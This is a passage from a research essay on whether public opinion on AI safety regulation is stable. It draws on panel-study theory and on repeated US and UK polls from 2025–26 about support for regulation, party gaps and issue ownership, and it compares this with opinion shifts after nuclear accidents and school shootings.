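Averaging more questions made opinions look considerably more stable among people who knew the parties' positions, but had little effect among those who got them wrong, much as in the public where 44 percent guess. Freeder and colleagues conclude that most of the instability is in the opinions themselves, and that 20 to 40 percent of Americans have stable views on a typical economic policy.

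Separate work on survey quality partly supports them. *Measurement error when surveying issue positions* attributes 76 percent of the variation in answers to real differences between people and 23 percent to random error. The single economic questions in the 1972–76 panel had an average correlation of 0.43. If they were as reliable as the questions in that paper, true stability over the four years would be about 0.43 / 0.76 = 0.57, much less than the 0.90 in the example. The comparison is rough because the questions came from different surveys, and a view that someone forms during an interview and soon forgets can still be counted as a real difference.

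General political knowledge and knowledge of party positions differ less in how well they predict stable opinions than the main argument of Freeder and colleagues suggests. In the 1992–96 American panel, stability rose from 0.38 in the fifth of the public with the least general knowledge to 0.84 in the fifth with the most, as large a gap as the one for party positions. When one analysis of the combined scales included both kinds of knowledge, each correct party placement counted about four times as much as each correct general answer. But the general knowledge tests were longer, so the differences in stability between the lowest and highest possible scores were much closer for the two kinds of knowledge.

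Many people know where the parties stand on some issues but not on others. The same person was about 12 percentage points more likely to stay on one side of an issue when they knew the parties' positions on it than when they didn't. Age, education and general attentiveness cannot explain this difference, because each person is compared only with themselves.

Knowledge had about twice this effect when the researchers counted it only for people who kept the same party or candidate and had agreed with it at the first interview. Those who knew their party's position but disagreed with it had views that "fluctuate wildly" on most issues. Response errors could partly explain this. A Democrat who misreads a question may give a Republican answer once, be placed in the group that disagrees, and then appear to change her mind when she answers correctly. But carelessness would not explain why knowing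 the parties' positions mattered so much.

Freeder and colleagues estimate that the share of the British public with at least moderately stable economic opinions fell from about 60 percent in the mid-1990s to about 40 percent by the end of the decade. Over the same period, the differences between the parties shrank and fewer people could tell them apart. This suggests that clear differences between parties may make opinions more stable in a way that party membership or loyalty alone does not.

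As long as the parties have no distinct positions on AI safety regulation, partisans lack this source of stability too. Still, some people's views on AI are probably more stable than those of people who got every party's position wrong. Freeder and colleagues chose issues on which the parties had distinct and fairly constant positions, so people who could not place the parties were often inattentive to politics. On AI, even attentive people may be unable to place the parties, but they can still draw on other knowledge and beliefs.

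### Mixed feelings and the news of the day

In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) offered an explanation between Converse's and Achen's, in which people can change their answers without guessing. They argued that most people have heard reasons on both sides of an issue and never reconciled them. People answer a survey question from whichever of these "considerations" come to mind, so they may answer differently a month later if different ones do.

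Someone who has six favorable and four unfavorable thoughts about AI regulation, and answers each poll from one chosen at random, would support regulation with a probability of 0.6. She would give the same answer twice with a probability of (0.6 × 0.6) + (0.4 × 0.4) = 0.52. If 1,000 such people were polled twice, about 600 would support regulation each time, but about 480 would change their answers. Each person's answers are unstable, but they still reveal that her thoughts are more favorable than not.

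Most instability in panels appears to be directionless in this way. Zaller and Feldman cite evidence from panels with three and five interviews that almost all of it is random rather than systematic. National support could still shift if something brought the same thoughts to many people's minds at once. If a month of stories about lost jobs or lost races with China made the unfavorable thoughts come to mind 60 percent of the time, support in the poll would fall from 600 to 400. Nobody would have learned a new argument, and support could recover when the stories stopped.

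Zaller developed this into the "receive-accept-sample" model. People receive messages from politicians and the media, accept those that fit their existing loyalties, and sample from what they have accepted when they answer a question. A committed partisan who hears both parties argue will mostly accept one side's arguments, so the thoughts they sample will mostly favor that side. An independent accepts more from both sides. This is the best theoretical reason to expect independents to have less stable opinions, but it applies only once the parties send opposing messages. Until then, partisans' thoughts about AI may be as mixed as independents'.

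In a later reassessment, Zaller acknowledged that the model had left out some attitudes that elites find harder to shape. It overlooked, among others, "issue publics", minorities who care intensely about one subject. Some voters may already form an issue public on AI. Their views could be firm while the wider public's remain mixed, and a national average would not show the difference.

### Is AI regulation an easy issue?

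Some policy opinions are fairly stable even among people who know little about the parties. Carmines and Stimson's distinction between easy and hard issues helps explain which ones. An easy issue is symbolic rather than technical, concerns the ends of policy more than the means, and has long been on the political agenda. People can respond to it instinctively, whereas a hard issue requires them to work out what a policy would do.

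Freeder and colleagues' results broadly fit this distinction. People who could not say where the parties stood still had moderately stable views on abortion and on busing children to desegregate schools. People who knowingly disagreed with their party also tended to keep their opinions on those issues, and on women's rights and marijuana. These people's opinions on economic policy were much less stable.

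AI safety regulation has features of both kinds. Whether companies should have to show that a powerful AI system is safe before selling it is a question about ends. Most people can answer it from their views on dangerous products. Which models a law should cover, who should test them and what result should stop a release are technical questions about means. The subject is also new to politics. A voter could therefore give the same answer on the general principle for years but contradictory answers about the details of a bill. That stable support for regulation would be real, but it would not help legislators much to choose between two versions of a bill.

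### Changing the vote or changing the opinion

When voters agree with their party on an issue, a survey taken at one time can't show which came first. They may have chosen the party because of the issue, or chosen it for another reason and then adopted its position. Panels can separate these explanations by recording both the opinion and the vote before voters learn where the parties stand.

Suppose a Republican supports mandatory testing of AI systems in January and learns in June that her party opposes it. If testing decides her vote, she is likely to keep her opinion and move toward the Democrats, but if she follows her party, she is likely to remain a Republican and turn against testing. Gabriel Lenz argued in 2012 that voters often change their opinions to match their party's, which political scientists call following.

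When voters follow their party, the stability of their opinions depends on the party. The Republican in this example might oppose testing at every later interview, and a researcher who first interviewed her in July would think her view was very firm. But it could change again if her party's position did. Such voters would make national support less predictable when the parties took sides, and perhaps more predictable afterwards.

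The evidence from Freeder and colleagues is consistent with many people following their party's positions but doesn't prove it, because they did not establish whether knowing those positions caused stable opinions. Someone who already cares about an issue has a reason to find out where the parties stand. People may also accept only their own side's arguments without consciously copying its position.

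Many Conservative Remain voters did the opposite in 2017. After their party took a clear side on Brexit, they left it rather than change their opinion. Brexit was a simple question about belonging to the EU, voters had recently made a public choice on it, and it dominated politics. None of this is true of AI regulation at present, so most partisans are more likely to adopt their party's position than to leave. People for whom AI is a leading concern could be the exception.

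### Do people without a party have less stable opinions?

To test the dealignment argument directly, researchers need to compare partisans and independents who know equal amounts about politics. Otherwise, a difference between them might come from knowledge rather than party ties. Independents include both well-informed people who distrust parties and people who pay no attention to politics, so averaging them together can hide the differences between these groups.

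The closest evidence gives the argument little support in the United States. According to Michigan State University, Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt (2023) found that people with stronger party identification had more stable policy attitudes in the Netherlands but not in the United States. In both countries, people who identified more strongly with the left or right had more stable attitudes. Political interest, age and education made no significant difference. An older British result is similar to the American one. Very strong Labour identifiers in the early 1970s had changed their policy views about as much as weaker ones.

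How strongly people identify with a party is slightly different from whether they have one at all. Freeder and colleagues came closer to examining the latter when they stopped counting party knowledge for people who preferred no party or candidate. Their estimate did not change, but that reveals little about how stable those people's opinions were, because there may have been too few of them to affect the estimate either way.

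Some evidence suggests that independents are more uncertain than partisans. *Are political-opinion pollsters missing ambivalence* found that similar shares of Republicans, Democrats and independents were ambivalent, between 30 and 50 percent, but among ambivalent people, independents felt it more strongly. This fits Zaller's expectation that independents hold a more even mix of thoughts. Ambivalence makes people more likely to change their answers, but it is not a change of opinion, and this comparison does not separate the effect of party from that of knowledge.

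It is also not clear that ideology could replace party as a source of stability. Kalmoe, a political scientist, used American surveys from five decades and found that only the most knowledgeable 20 to 30 percent of citizens have coherent and stable ideological orientations. Kalmoe attributes much of ideology's apparent influence to party identity. This account is hard to reconcile with the finding that education and political interest made no difference, though calling oneself a conservative is a less demanding test than holding a consistent set of conservative views.

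Party identification remains much steadier than most political attitudes. *Partisan Stability During Turbulent Times* reports that it changed at a "glacial pace" in American panels between 2011 and 2020. In one panel, a disturbance that moved someone's party identification by 0.21 points on the scale had an effect of only 0.04 points after four months and 0.01 after eight. Americans who have a party will therefore probably still identify with it when it takes a position on AI. The panels do not yet show that people without a party have less stable policy opinions than equally knowledgeable people with one.

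### What AI surveys have repeated

Some surveys have repeated questions about AI without following the same people, as a panel does. The AI, Morality, and Sentience survey, described in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), asked American adults the same questions in 2021 and 2023. To keep the results comparable, its researchers excluded anyone who had already taken part, so the survey cannot measure whether individuals' opinions were stable.

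*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) used identical questions in 2022 and 2023, including one on support for government regulation of AI in general. But people in politics tend to give more consistent answers than the public, so even very stable answers from these officials would be weak evidence that voters' opinions are stable.

A panel designed for this question would interview the same adults at least three times, so that researchers could separate noise from gradual change. It would include several questions on AI safety regulation, separate questions on data centers, and questions about where respondents think each party stands. It would also need to be large, because only about one American adult in ten leans toward neither party. A panel of 1,000 would start with roughly 100 such people, and fewer would remain by the third interview. Dividing them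 by political knowledge would leave too few people to detect anything but a very large difference.

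## Repeated polls: how support for AI regulation has moved

Until someone runs a panel of that kind, the best evidence on AI comes from pollsters who have asked the same question more than once, each time with a new sample. These polls show only net change, but they would reveal a swing in national support. From December 2025 to October 2026, American support for regulation rose a little, the priority people gave AI rose much more, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans probably widened.

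### How big a change has to be

Two polls usually give slightly different results even if nobody has changed their mind, because they reach different people. If a share p of the public holds a view, and pollsters interview n₁ people the first time and n₂ the second, chance alone will keep the difference within this margin about 19 times in 20:

margin = 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n₁ + p(1 − p)/n₂]

When opinion is evenly split, p is 0.5, and the margins are

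two polls of 1,000 people: 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000 + 0.25/1,000) ≈ 0.044, or 4.4 points

two groups of 150 independents: 1.96 × √(0.25/150 + 0.25/150) ≈ 0.113, or 11.3 points

A change in support of less than about four points among the whole public, or about eleven among independents, may be sampling error. These figures assume simple random samples. Some pollsters recruit online volunteers instead, and most weight the answers to match the population, so the real uncertainty is usually larger.

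### Support has risen slowly from a high level

The most useful American comparison comes from Navigator Research, a polling project whose advisers include progressive strategists and people from labor unions. In its first reading, in December 2025, 60 percent of registered voters wanted more regulation of AI to limit its potential negative impact on society (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025, *Views of AI and data centers*). By October 2026 the figure was 66 percent, and only 12 percent wanted less (Navigator Research, 2026, *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*). The first poll had about 1,000 respondents, and if the second did too, the real rise was probably between 2 and 10 points.

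Responses to a second repeated question moved the same way. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found that 64 percent of likely voters in September 2026 thought government needed to regulate AI, up from 61 percent in March. The change is within the margin of error for polls of this size, so this result alone does not establish a rise, but it does make a large fall over those six months unlikely.

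Pollsters have not asked about regulation for long enough to cover two national elections, but one question about concern does go back that far. Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, gives six years of results from Pew Research Center, which asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in 2022. It jumped to 52 percent in 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and has since stayed between 50 and 52 percent. Those last three years included a presidential election and a change of government. The series shows one lasting increase rather than a swing at each election, though it measures concern and not support for regulation.

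Annual polls can miss shorter swings, and feelings about AI do seem to change quickly. In September 2026, 42 percent of Americans viewed AI favorably and 51 percent unfavorably. A month later, Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reported 46 percent favorable and 45 percent unfavorable. Net favorability therefore rose 10 points in a month, slightly more than sampling error would explain in two polls of 1,000. Support for regulation could also have risen and fallen between December and October without either poll showing it.

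Other repeated questions concern AI's effects or particular uses of it. In September 2026, 39 percent of adults thought AI was having a negative impact on society, according to Lange's *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Reuters, 2026). This was the highest share since Reuters and the polling company Ipsos began asking in March, but it was only 3 points above August's, which is again within the margin of error. Opposition to letting the US government use AI to choose targets for military strikes changed more, rising from 49 percent in August 2025 to 57 percent in the next Reuters/Ipsos poll, in October 2026, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026).

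Britain has fewer repeated polls. Two research institutes, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, surveyed the public in 2022–23 and again in 2024–25. The share who said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62 to 72 percent. Each survey had more than 3,500 respondents, so sampling error could explain only about 2 of those 10 points. The 2024 general election took place between the surveys and saw exceptional vote switching, so support for AI rules grew while British votes were highly unstable. However, the question measures comfort with AI rather than support for any particular law, and the national totals cannot show whether people without a party changed their views more than others did.

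### AI has become a higher priority

Navigator Research also asks Americans to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share choosing AI rose from 7 percent in December 2025 to 11 percent in August 2026, 16 percent in September and 21 percent in October, the fastest growth of any issue on the list that year. Each poll surveyed 1,000 people, so the 14-point rise has a margin of error of about 3 points, and even the monthly increases of 5 points are larger than chance would normally produce.

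The share of people who made AI a priority tripled, while support for regulation grew by a tenth. This suggests that most people already favored regulation and some of them began to care about it more. A politician who noticed only the growing attention could wrongly conclude that people had changed their minds about regulation.

AI still ranked far below inflation and the cost of living (61 percent), jobs and the economy (44 percent) and healthcare (41 percent). It was level with crime and taxes. The series ends in early October, so we can't tell from it whether AI will keep this rank once news coverage shifts to other topics.

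AI looks much more important when pollsters ask about it alone. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reported that 77 percent of registered voters in a May 2026 Fox News poll thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Three months later, only 11 percent put AI among their top five issues. Both answers can be sincere, because people can call any number of issues urgent but must leave some out of a short list. Similarly, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reported that 49 percent of adults in a July 2026 Pew poll were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, close to the 54 percent who were very concerned about electricity prices. The top-five question is the best guide to salience among these measures because it is the only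 one that makes people compare AI with other issues.

### Steady totals and moving parties

Pew's national figure hardly changed between 2023 and 2025, but the figures for both parties' supporters did. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) divides the answers by party, counting independents who lean toward a party as its supporters.

| More concerned than excited about AI | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
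|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats and Democratic leaners | 46% | 51% | +5 |
| Republicans and Republican leaners | 59% | 50% | −9 |
| All adults | 52% | 50% | −2 |

Republicans had been more worried than Democrats since the series began, but by 2025 the gap had closed. Donald Trump returned to office in January of that year and promoted rapid AI development, which may have reassured some of his supporters. His return cannot explain all of the movement, because the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited had already risen 15 points under a Democratic president, from 31 percent in 2021.

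On regulation, a gap has opened in the other direction. In Russell and colleagues' December 2025 figures, 63 percent of Democrats and 59 percent of Republicans wanted more of it, a difference of 4 points. In October 2026 the shares were 74 and 61 percent, a difference of 13. A change in a gap is harder to measure than a change in a single figure, because it combines the sampling error of four groups. If each poll had 400 Democrats and 400 Republicans, the margin would be

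1.96 × √[(0.63 × 0.37 + 0.59 × 0.41 + 0.74 × 0.26 + 0.61 × 0.39) / 400] ≈ 0.093, or 9.3 points

The measured gap grew by 9 points, a change small enough that sampling error could just account for it. The 11-point rise among Democrats is more certain, because the margin of error for one group of that size is about 6 points.

Republican support for regulation was 2 points higher in October than in December, so any widening of the gap did not come from Republicans turning against regulation. If opinion divides as parties take sides, as predicted, support should fall in one party while it rises in the other. So far, support has risen but has not fallen in either party.

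Views of AI companies have split more clearly by party. The Harris Poll, a market research firm, scores the reputations of well-known American companies each year for the news site Axios. OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems*. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X, but Anthropic's was only 1 point in 2026. Anthropic had clashed with the Trump administration earlier that year over its refusal to lift safeguards against the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. People may therefore be judging these companies partly by their relations with the president.

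People who like AI, or the companies that make it, do not usually oppose regulating it. In October, 54 percent of Republicans viewed AI favorably and 61 percent wanted more regulation, so at least some held both views. Navigator Research found that 57 percent of people who love the technology wanted more regulation. Support for regulating AI companies need not split by party, even if opinions of the companies continue to.

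Beliefs about who gains and loses from AI may be another source of division. Borwein and colleagues surveyed about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada and sorted them into four groups by how they thought AI would affect prices, products and jobs. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, reports that these beliefs already align with political preferences. People who saw AI as a threat favored policies to delay or prevent job losses, while optimists preferred to help workers adapt. A single survey cannot show whether partisan differences are growing, and this one concerned jobs rather than safety. But voters who want AI restricted to protect jobs may also support safety laws that slow it down, which would bring an existing party division into the safety debate.

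### Have independents moved more than partisans?

Between the two Navigator polls, support for more regulation rose 4 points among independents (from 52 to 56 percent), 11 points among Democrats and 2 points among Republicans. If weak party ties made opinions on AI unstable, independents should have changed their answers more than partisans, but their support rose less than Democrats' did.

Partisans' feelings about AI itself have also swung quickly. Navigator Research reports that AI's net favorability among Republicans (the share with a favorable view minus the share with an unfavorable one) was +17 in December 2025, −1 in September 2026 and +15 in October. The 16-point rise came in a month that included an AI summit at which President Trump said companies should regulate themselves. Among men aged 55 and over, the rise was 22 points. Navigator singled out these two groups for their large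 movements, and among many subgroups a few will move a long way by chance. Even so, party ties did not keep Republicans' feelings about AI steady.

None of this settles the matter, because the number of independents in most polls is too small. With 150 of them in each Navigator poll, the 4-point rise would be compatible with anything from a fall of 7 points to a rise of 15. Independents could have moved more than Democrats without the polls showing it. The number needed in each poll to tell a 4-point change from chance is

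n = 2 × 0.25 × (1.96 / 0.04)² ≈ 1,200

Only about one adult in ten leans toward neither party, so a poll would need roughly 12,000 respondents to include more than a thousand of these pure independents. Pollsters can instead interview extra independents, as Navigator did in December when it added 102, but adding a thousand would be expensive.

Combining polls carelessly can also make independents look volatile. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* found in February and March 2026 that 72 percent of independents thought government had done too little to regulate AI. If this result were placed between the two Navigator figures, independents' support would appear to rise from 52 to 72 percent and then fall to 56 within a year. The same sequence would be 59, 53 and 61 percent for Republicans, and 63, 77 and 74 percent for Democrats. This would look like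 strong evidence for the dealignment argument, because independents' support would swing most.

But the two organizations asked different people different questions. Annenberg asked whether government has done too little so far, while Navigator asked what should happen next. Annenberg surveyed adult citizens and counted independents who lean toward a party as partisans, so roughly a tenth of its sample would be independents if the sample resembles the country. With a group that small, the margin of error on the 72 percent figure alone is about 8 points in either direction.

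Polls differ on whether independents are more or less supportive than partisans. Independents were the least supportive group in both Navigator polls, fell between the parties in Annenberg's, and nearly matched Democrats in Fox's. Navigator's figures for independents may be low partly because some of them pay little attention to politics and had no view. Repeated polls therefore don't support the dealignment argument, but they are too imprecise to refute it.

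### What the wording changes

Almost every recent American poll finds a majority for regulation or caution, but the gap between the parties depends heavily on the question. Two polls from September 2026 asked about the technology rather than policy. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reported one for the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers the other.

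| Source | Date (2026) | View | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balara | May | Protecting the public should come before promoting innovation | 80% | 83% | 82% | 77% | 6 |
| Navigator Research | October | There should be more regulation | 66% | 74% | 56% | 61% | 13 |
| 商傳媒 | October | Government regulation should be stricter | – | 80% | – | 61% | 19 |
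| Labow | September | AI is developing too fast | 64% | 76% | – | 54% | 22 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 77% | 72% | 53% | 24 |
| YouGov | September | The risks of AI are very serious | – | 53% | 45% | 29% | 24 |

The party gap is smallest when people choose between protection and innovation, and much larger when they judge what government has done. Some Republicans who favor more regulation may be unwilling to say that government has done "too little" because they hear it as a criticism of President Trump. Anderson and Bishop's results suggest that such judgments depend on who is in charge. In March 2025, 54 percent of Republicans but only 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while a third of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. A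 Democrat who strongly favors AI regulation could still distrust the Trump administration to carry it out.

The size of the majority also depends on the alternative that pollsters offer. *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* reports AI Policy Institute polls from January and February 2026 of likely voters in closely contested House districts and Senate states. In both polls, 81 percent wanted "guardrails" for AI, and 6 to 8 percent preferred no regulation. Rasmussen instead offered the option that government should stay out of the way and let the free market decide, and 26 percent chose it. That is a familiar conservative position, whereas "no regulation" sounds reckless. Rasmussen's figure of 64 percent support is probably closer to what would remain after opponents made their case.

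The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, says it exists to educate policymakers and the public about the urgent need for oversight of AI, and its sister organization lobbies for a policy agenda. Navigator aims to help progressive allies with their messages, and its question on regulation mentions AI's potential negative impact. These interests don't make the results false, and Fox's poll, which a Democratic and a Republican firm conducted together, found an equally large majority for protecting the public. An advocate's poll can also fairly measure change if the wording stays the same, because any bias in the question should affect both readings about equally. It is less reliable for estimating how many people would support a particular law.

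People agree less about who should regulate AI. When Navigator let respondents pick up to three bodies they most trusted to do it, 48 percent chose independent experts, 33 percent a new federal agency and 21 percent the AI companies themselves. In Fox's poll, slightly more voters gave a great deal of responsibility to the technology industry (54 percent) than to the federal government (51 percent). Voters who consistently support regulation may therefore still dislike the agency that a bill would create.

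### Safety against competition with China

Slowing AI development is popular when pollsters mention no drawbacks. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 percent of adults thought a slowdown would be good, and 13 percent thought it would be bad. Lange also reports that 73 percent thought developing AI safely and responsibly was more important than staying ahead of other countries, while 23 percent thought staying ahead was more important.

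A Politico poll from the same month found no such majority. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63 percent said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk. Trump's voters were especially likely to value keeping a lead over other countries, including China. The polls probably differ because of how they described the tradeoff. Few people will reject safe and responsible development, but more will object to a slowdown that might let a rival win.

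This trade-off could divide the parties even though both favor regulation. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that competing with countries like China should be a high priority in AI policy, while similar shares of both wanted AI kept under human control. Trump has opposed a slowdown, arguing that China would gain from it. In Fox's poll, about six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate its AI rules with other countries, while about six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone.

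A voter could support mandatory testing of new models but oppose a slowdown, since testing is a different policy. But opponents of testing can argue that it will hand the lead to China, and the Politico result suggests that this argument could reduce support considerably. If it did, the cause would be a newly prominent drawback that people can weigh whether or not they identify with a party.

### Neither party owns the issue

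Issue ownership is the public's belief that one party handles an issue better than its rivals. Five American polls from 2026 give very different impressions of issue ownership on AI.

| Source | Date (2026) | Democrats | Republicans | Neither, no difference or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniller and colleagues, which party people agree with | July | – | – | 51% (neither) |
| New York Times/Siena, which party voters trust more | September | 40% | 42% | 18% (all other answers) |
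| Labow, which party would do a better job | September | 23% | 21% | 39% (neither) |
| Quinnipiac, which party would do a better job | September | 42% | 29% | 29% |
| Navigator Research, which side people trust | October | 32% | 23% | 44% |

*Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports the New York Times/Siena figures, and *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (Quinnipiac University, 2026) reports the Quinnipiac figures. In the AP-NORC poll that Labow reports, nearly two in ten respondents trusted both parties equally. Rasmussen also found a significant Democratic advantage in September.

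Much of the difference between the polls is in how many people favor any party at all. Quinnipiac counted "no difference" only when respondents volunteered it, and 71 percent named a party. The AP-NORC results list "neither" as a separate answer, and only 44 percent preferred one party. Many people who name a party when pushed evidently have little confidence in it.

The lead also varies too much for sampling error to explain. Republicans were 2 points ahead in the New York Times/Siena poll, and Democrats were 13 ahead in Quinnipiac's two weeks later. That is a difference of 15 points, and two polls of 1,000 people should differ by no more than about 8. Quinnipiac's figure may partly reflect the general mood, because Democrats had almost the same lead, 12 points, when voters said which party they wanted to control the House. But the mood cannot explain the Times result, since Democrats led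 on every other issue in that poll. Results there also differed widely by age, with Republicans ahead by 15 points among people aged 45 to 64 and behind by 32 among those under 30.

Trust in the parties on AI has probably moved more since December 2025 than support for regulation has. Russell and colleagues found Republicans ahead by 25 to 23 percent that month, and by October Navigator found Democrats ahead by 32 to 23. Navigator's report describes the Republican side as "Trump and Republicans", so a change in wording may account for some of the shift. Most of the shift came from people who had previously trusted neither side or were unsure. In October, 44 percent were still in that group, compared with 26 percent on the economy and 20 percent on immigration.

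Dissatisfaction with Trump has not given Democrats a matching advantage. In the October Navigator poll, 52 percent of Americans disapproved of how he was handling AI, but only 32 percent trusted Democrats with it. According to Axios, the public was uncertain because Trump wanted to develop the technology as fast as possible, other Republicans were more cautious, and Democrats had no common plan.

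People give more partisan answers when pollsters name political leaders. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have handled various issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans said she would. That 65-point gap was the smallest for any issue in the survey, but nearly three times the gap on whether government has done too little. Voters' answers also reflect their feelings about Harris and Trump, so the question exaggerates how far they disagree about AI itself.

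Party loyalty does not always extend to trust on AI. Ortutay and Sanders report that only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI, and roughly three in ten in each group trusted neither party. Most of these people will still vote for their party, but they do not yet look to it for an answer on AI.

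## Before-and-after studies: what sudden events do to opinion

Polls taken months apart can show that opinion changed, but not why. To find out whether a particular event changed it, researchers compare answers from shortly before and shortly after the event. They have had many chances to study public demands for stricter control of nuclear power after accidents and of guns after mass shootings. Opinion often moved sharply after these events, and in several cases it went most of the way back within a year. The AI events of 2026 have so far produced no clear jump in support for regulation.

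### Two ways to isolate an event

An interrupted time series uses polls from before an event to predict what later polls would have found without it. Suppose support for nuclear power is falling by 2 points a year, from 60 to 58 to 56 percent, and an accident happens before the next poll. The trend predicts 54 percent. If the poll finds 46, support has fallen by 10 points, but the trend accounts for 2 of them, so the estimated effect of the accident is a drop of 54 − 46 = 8 points.

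This design assumes that the existing trend would have continued without the event, that nothing else moved opinion at the same time, and that pollsters kept the question and their methods the same. It also needs several polls from before the event, because a single poll can't show a trend.

The other design needs only one survey, but an event must happen while interviews are under way. Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández (2020), in *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design*, explain how to compare people who answered before the event with people who answered after it. Their example is the January 2015 attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo, which happened during the European Social Survey's interviews in France. Both groups answer the same questions, only days or weeks apart.

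The comparison depends on two assumptions. One, "excludability", is that the date of the interview affects answers only through the event. The 2016 terrorist attack in Nice fell on Bastille Day, so a change in French opinion that week could have come from the attack or from the holiday. Reactions to an event cause a milder problem. If a government responds well to an attack, a survey measures the combined effect of both, and the next attack may have a different effect.

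The other assumption, "ignorability", is that people who answered early and late would have given similar answers if nothing had happened. Often they would not. In 18 of the 21 countries in the 2014 European Social Survey, people who took more attempts to reach tended to give their interviews later. Those who answered early were older, less educated and less likely to have a job. Suppose 70 percent of older people and 50 percent of younger people support a policy, and older people make up half of the early group but a quarter of the late one. Support would be

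early group: (0.50 × 70) + (0.50 × 50) = 60 percent

late group: (0.25 × 70) + (0.75 × 50) = 55 percent

The survey would show a fall of 5 points even though nobody had changed their mind. Researchers can correct for age, education and region, but correcting for party identification is risky because the event may have changed it. If a scandal drives doubtful supporters out of the governing party, those who remain will look more loyal than the party's supporters did before. Researchers studying whether partisans or independents react more to a shock therefore need to know which party people identified with before it happened.

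Even careful comparisons produce false alarms. Frese (2026), in *Type I Error Inflation in Unexpected Event During Survey Designs*, reports more than 45 million placebo tests, which look for the effects of events that never took place. Standard methods should find an effect about 5 percent of the time by chance, but they did so more than twice as often. A single before-and-after result that barely passes the usual significance test is therefore weak evidence.

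### Nuclear accidents

In CBS News polls, 69 percent of Americans approved of building more nuclear plants in 1977. Approval was 46 percent after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and 34 percent after the 1986 accident at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union. It had recovered to 57 percent by 2008 and was 43 percent just after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan.

These polls were years apart, so the accidents may explain only part of each fall. Rosa and Dunlap's 1994 review of three decades of polling shows that support partly recovered in the months after Three Mile Island, but opposition then grew in the early 1980s, well before Chernobyl. Construction costs were rising sharply in those years, and Three Mile Island may have made people readier to believe other bad news about the industry.

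Fukushima's effect on Americans was much shorter. Gallup asked about nuclear energy about a week before the accident, and 57 percent were in favor. A year later the figure was again 57 percent. Support then fell to 44 percent in 2016 without a new accident, and Gallup linked the decline to cheap gasoline. This slow decline was larger than any effect of Fukushima that remained after a year.

British opinion recovered quickly too. In Ipsos MORI polls for the Nuclear Industry Association, a trade body, support for building new nuclear plants fell from 47 percent in late 2010 to 36 percent in June 2011, then rose to 50 percent that December. Opposition had also increased after Chernobyl, but the government approved a new reactor at Sizewell less than a year later.

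An accident's effect on public opinion depends on its severity and on whether people think something similar could happen to them. Fukushima was far worse than Three Mile Island, and public trust in nuclear power collapsed in Japan. But Americans and Britons could regard the earthquake and tsunami that triggered it as unlikely at home. People may similarly discount an AI disaster if they can blame it on one careless company or a foreign government.

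### Mass shootings

Gallup has regularly asked Americans whether laws on the sale of firearms should be more strict, less strict or kept as they are. The table shows the share who wanted stricter laws before and after three school shootings.

| Shooting | Last poll before | First poll after | Following October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandy Hook, December 2012 | 43% (October 2011) | 58% | 49% |
| Parkland, February 2018 | 60% (October 2017) | 67% | 61% |
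| Uvalde, May 2022 | 52% (October 2021) | 66% | 57% |

Support rose by 7 to 15 points each time, then fell by more than half of that gain within ten months. Gallup took the "before" poll for Parkland in October 2017, days after a gunman killed dozens of people at a concert in Las Vegas, so support had probably already risen. The table therefore probably understates how far support after Parkland stood above its normal level.

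These results are the best evidence so far for the prediction that opinion swings with events. Independents also moved more than partisans after Uvalde. Support for stricter gun laws rose by about 20 points among independents and about 15 among Republicans. Democrats barely moved, but more than 90 percent of them already wanted stricter laws, so their support could not rise much. Republicans are the fairer comparison, and independents moved only slightly more than they did.

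Guns differ from AI because the parties took sides on them long ago. An independent hears strong arguments from both parties, and a shooting may briefly make one side's arguments more memorable, as Zaller's model predicts. Because the parties disagree, their supporters can also react to the same event in opposite ways. Barney and Schaffner (2019) followed the same people over time and found that living near a mass shooting had little effect on average support for gun control, but Democrats tended to become more supportive and Republicans less.

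### Attention fades, but opinion need not

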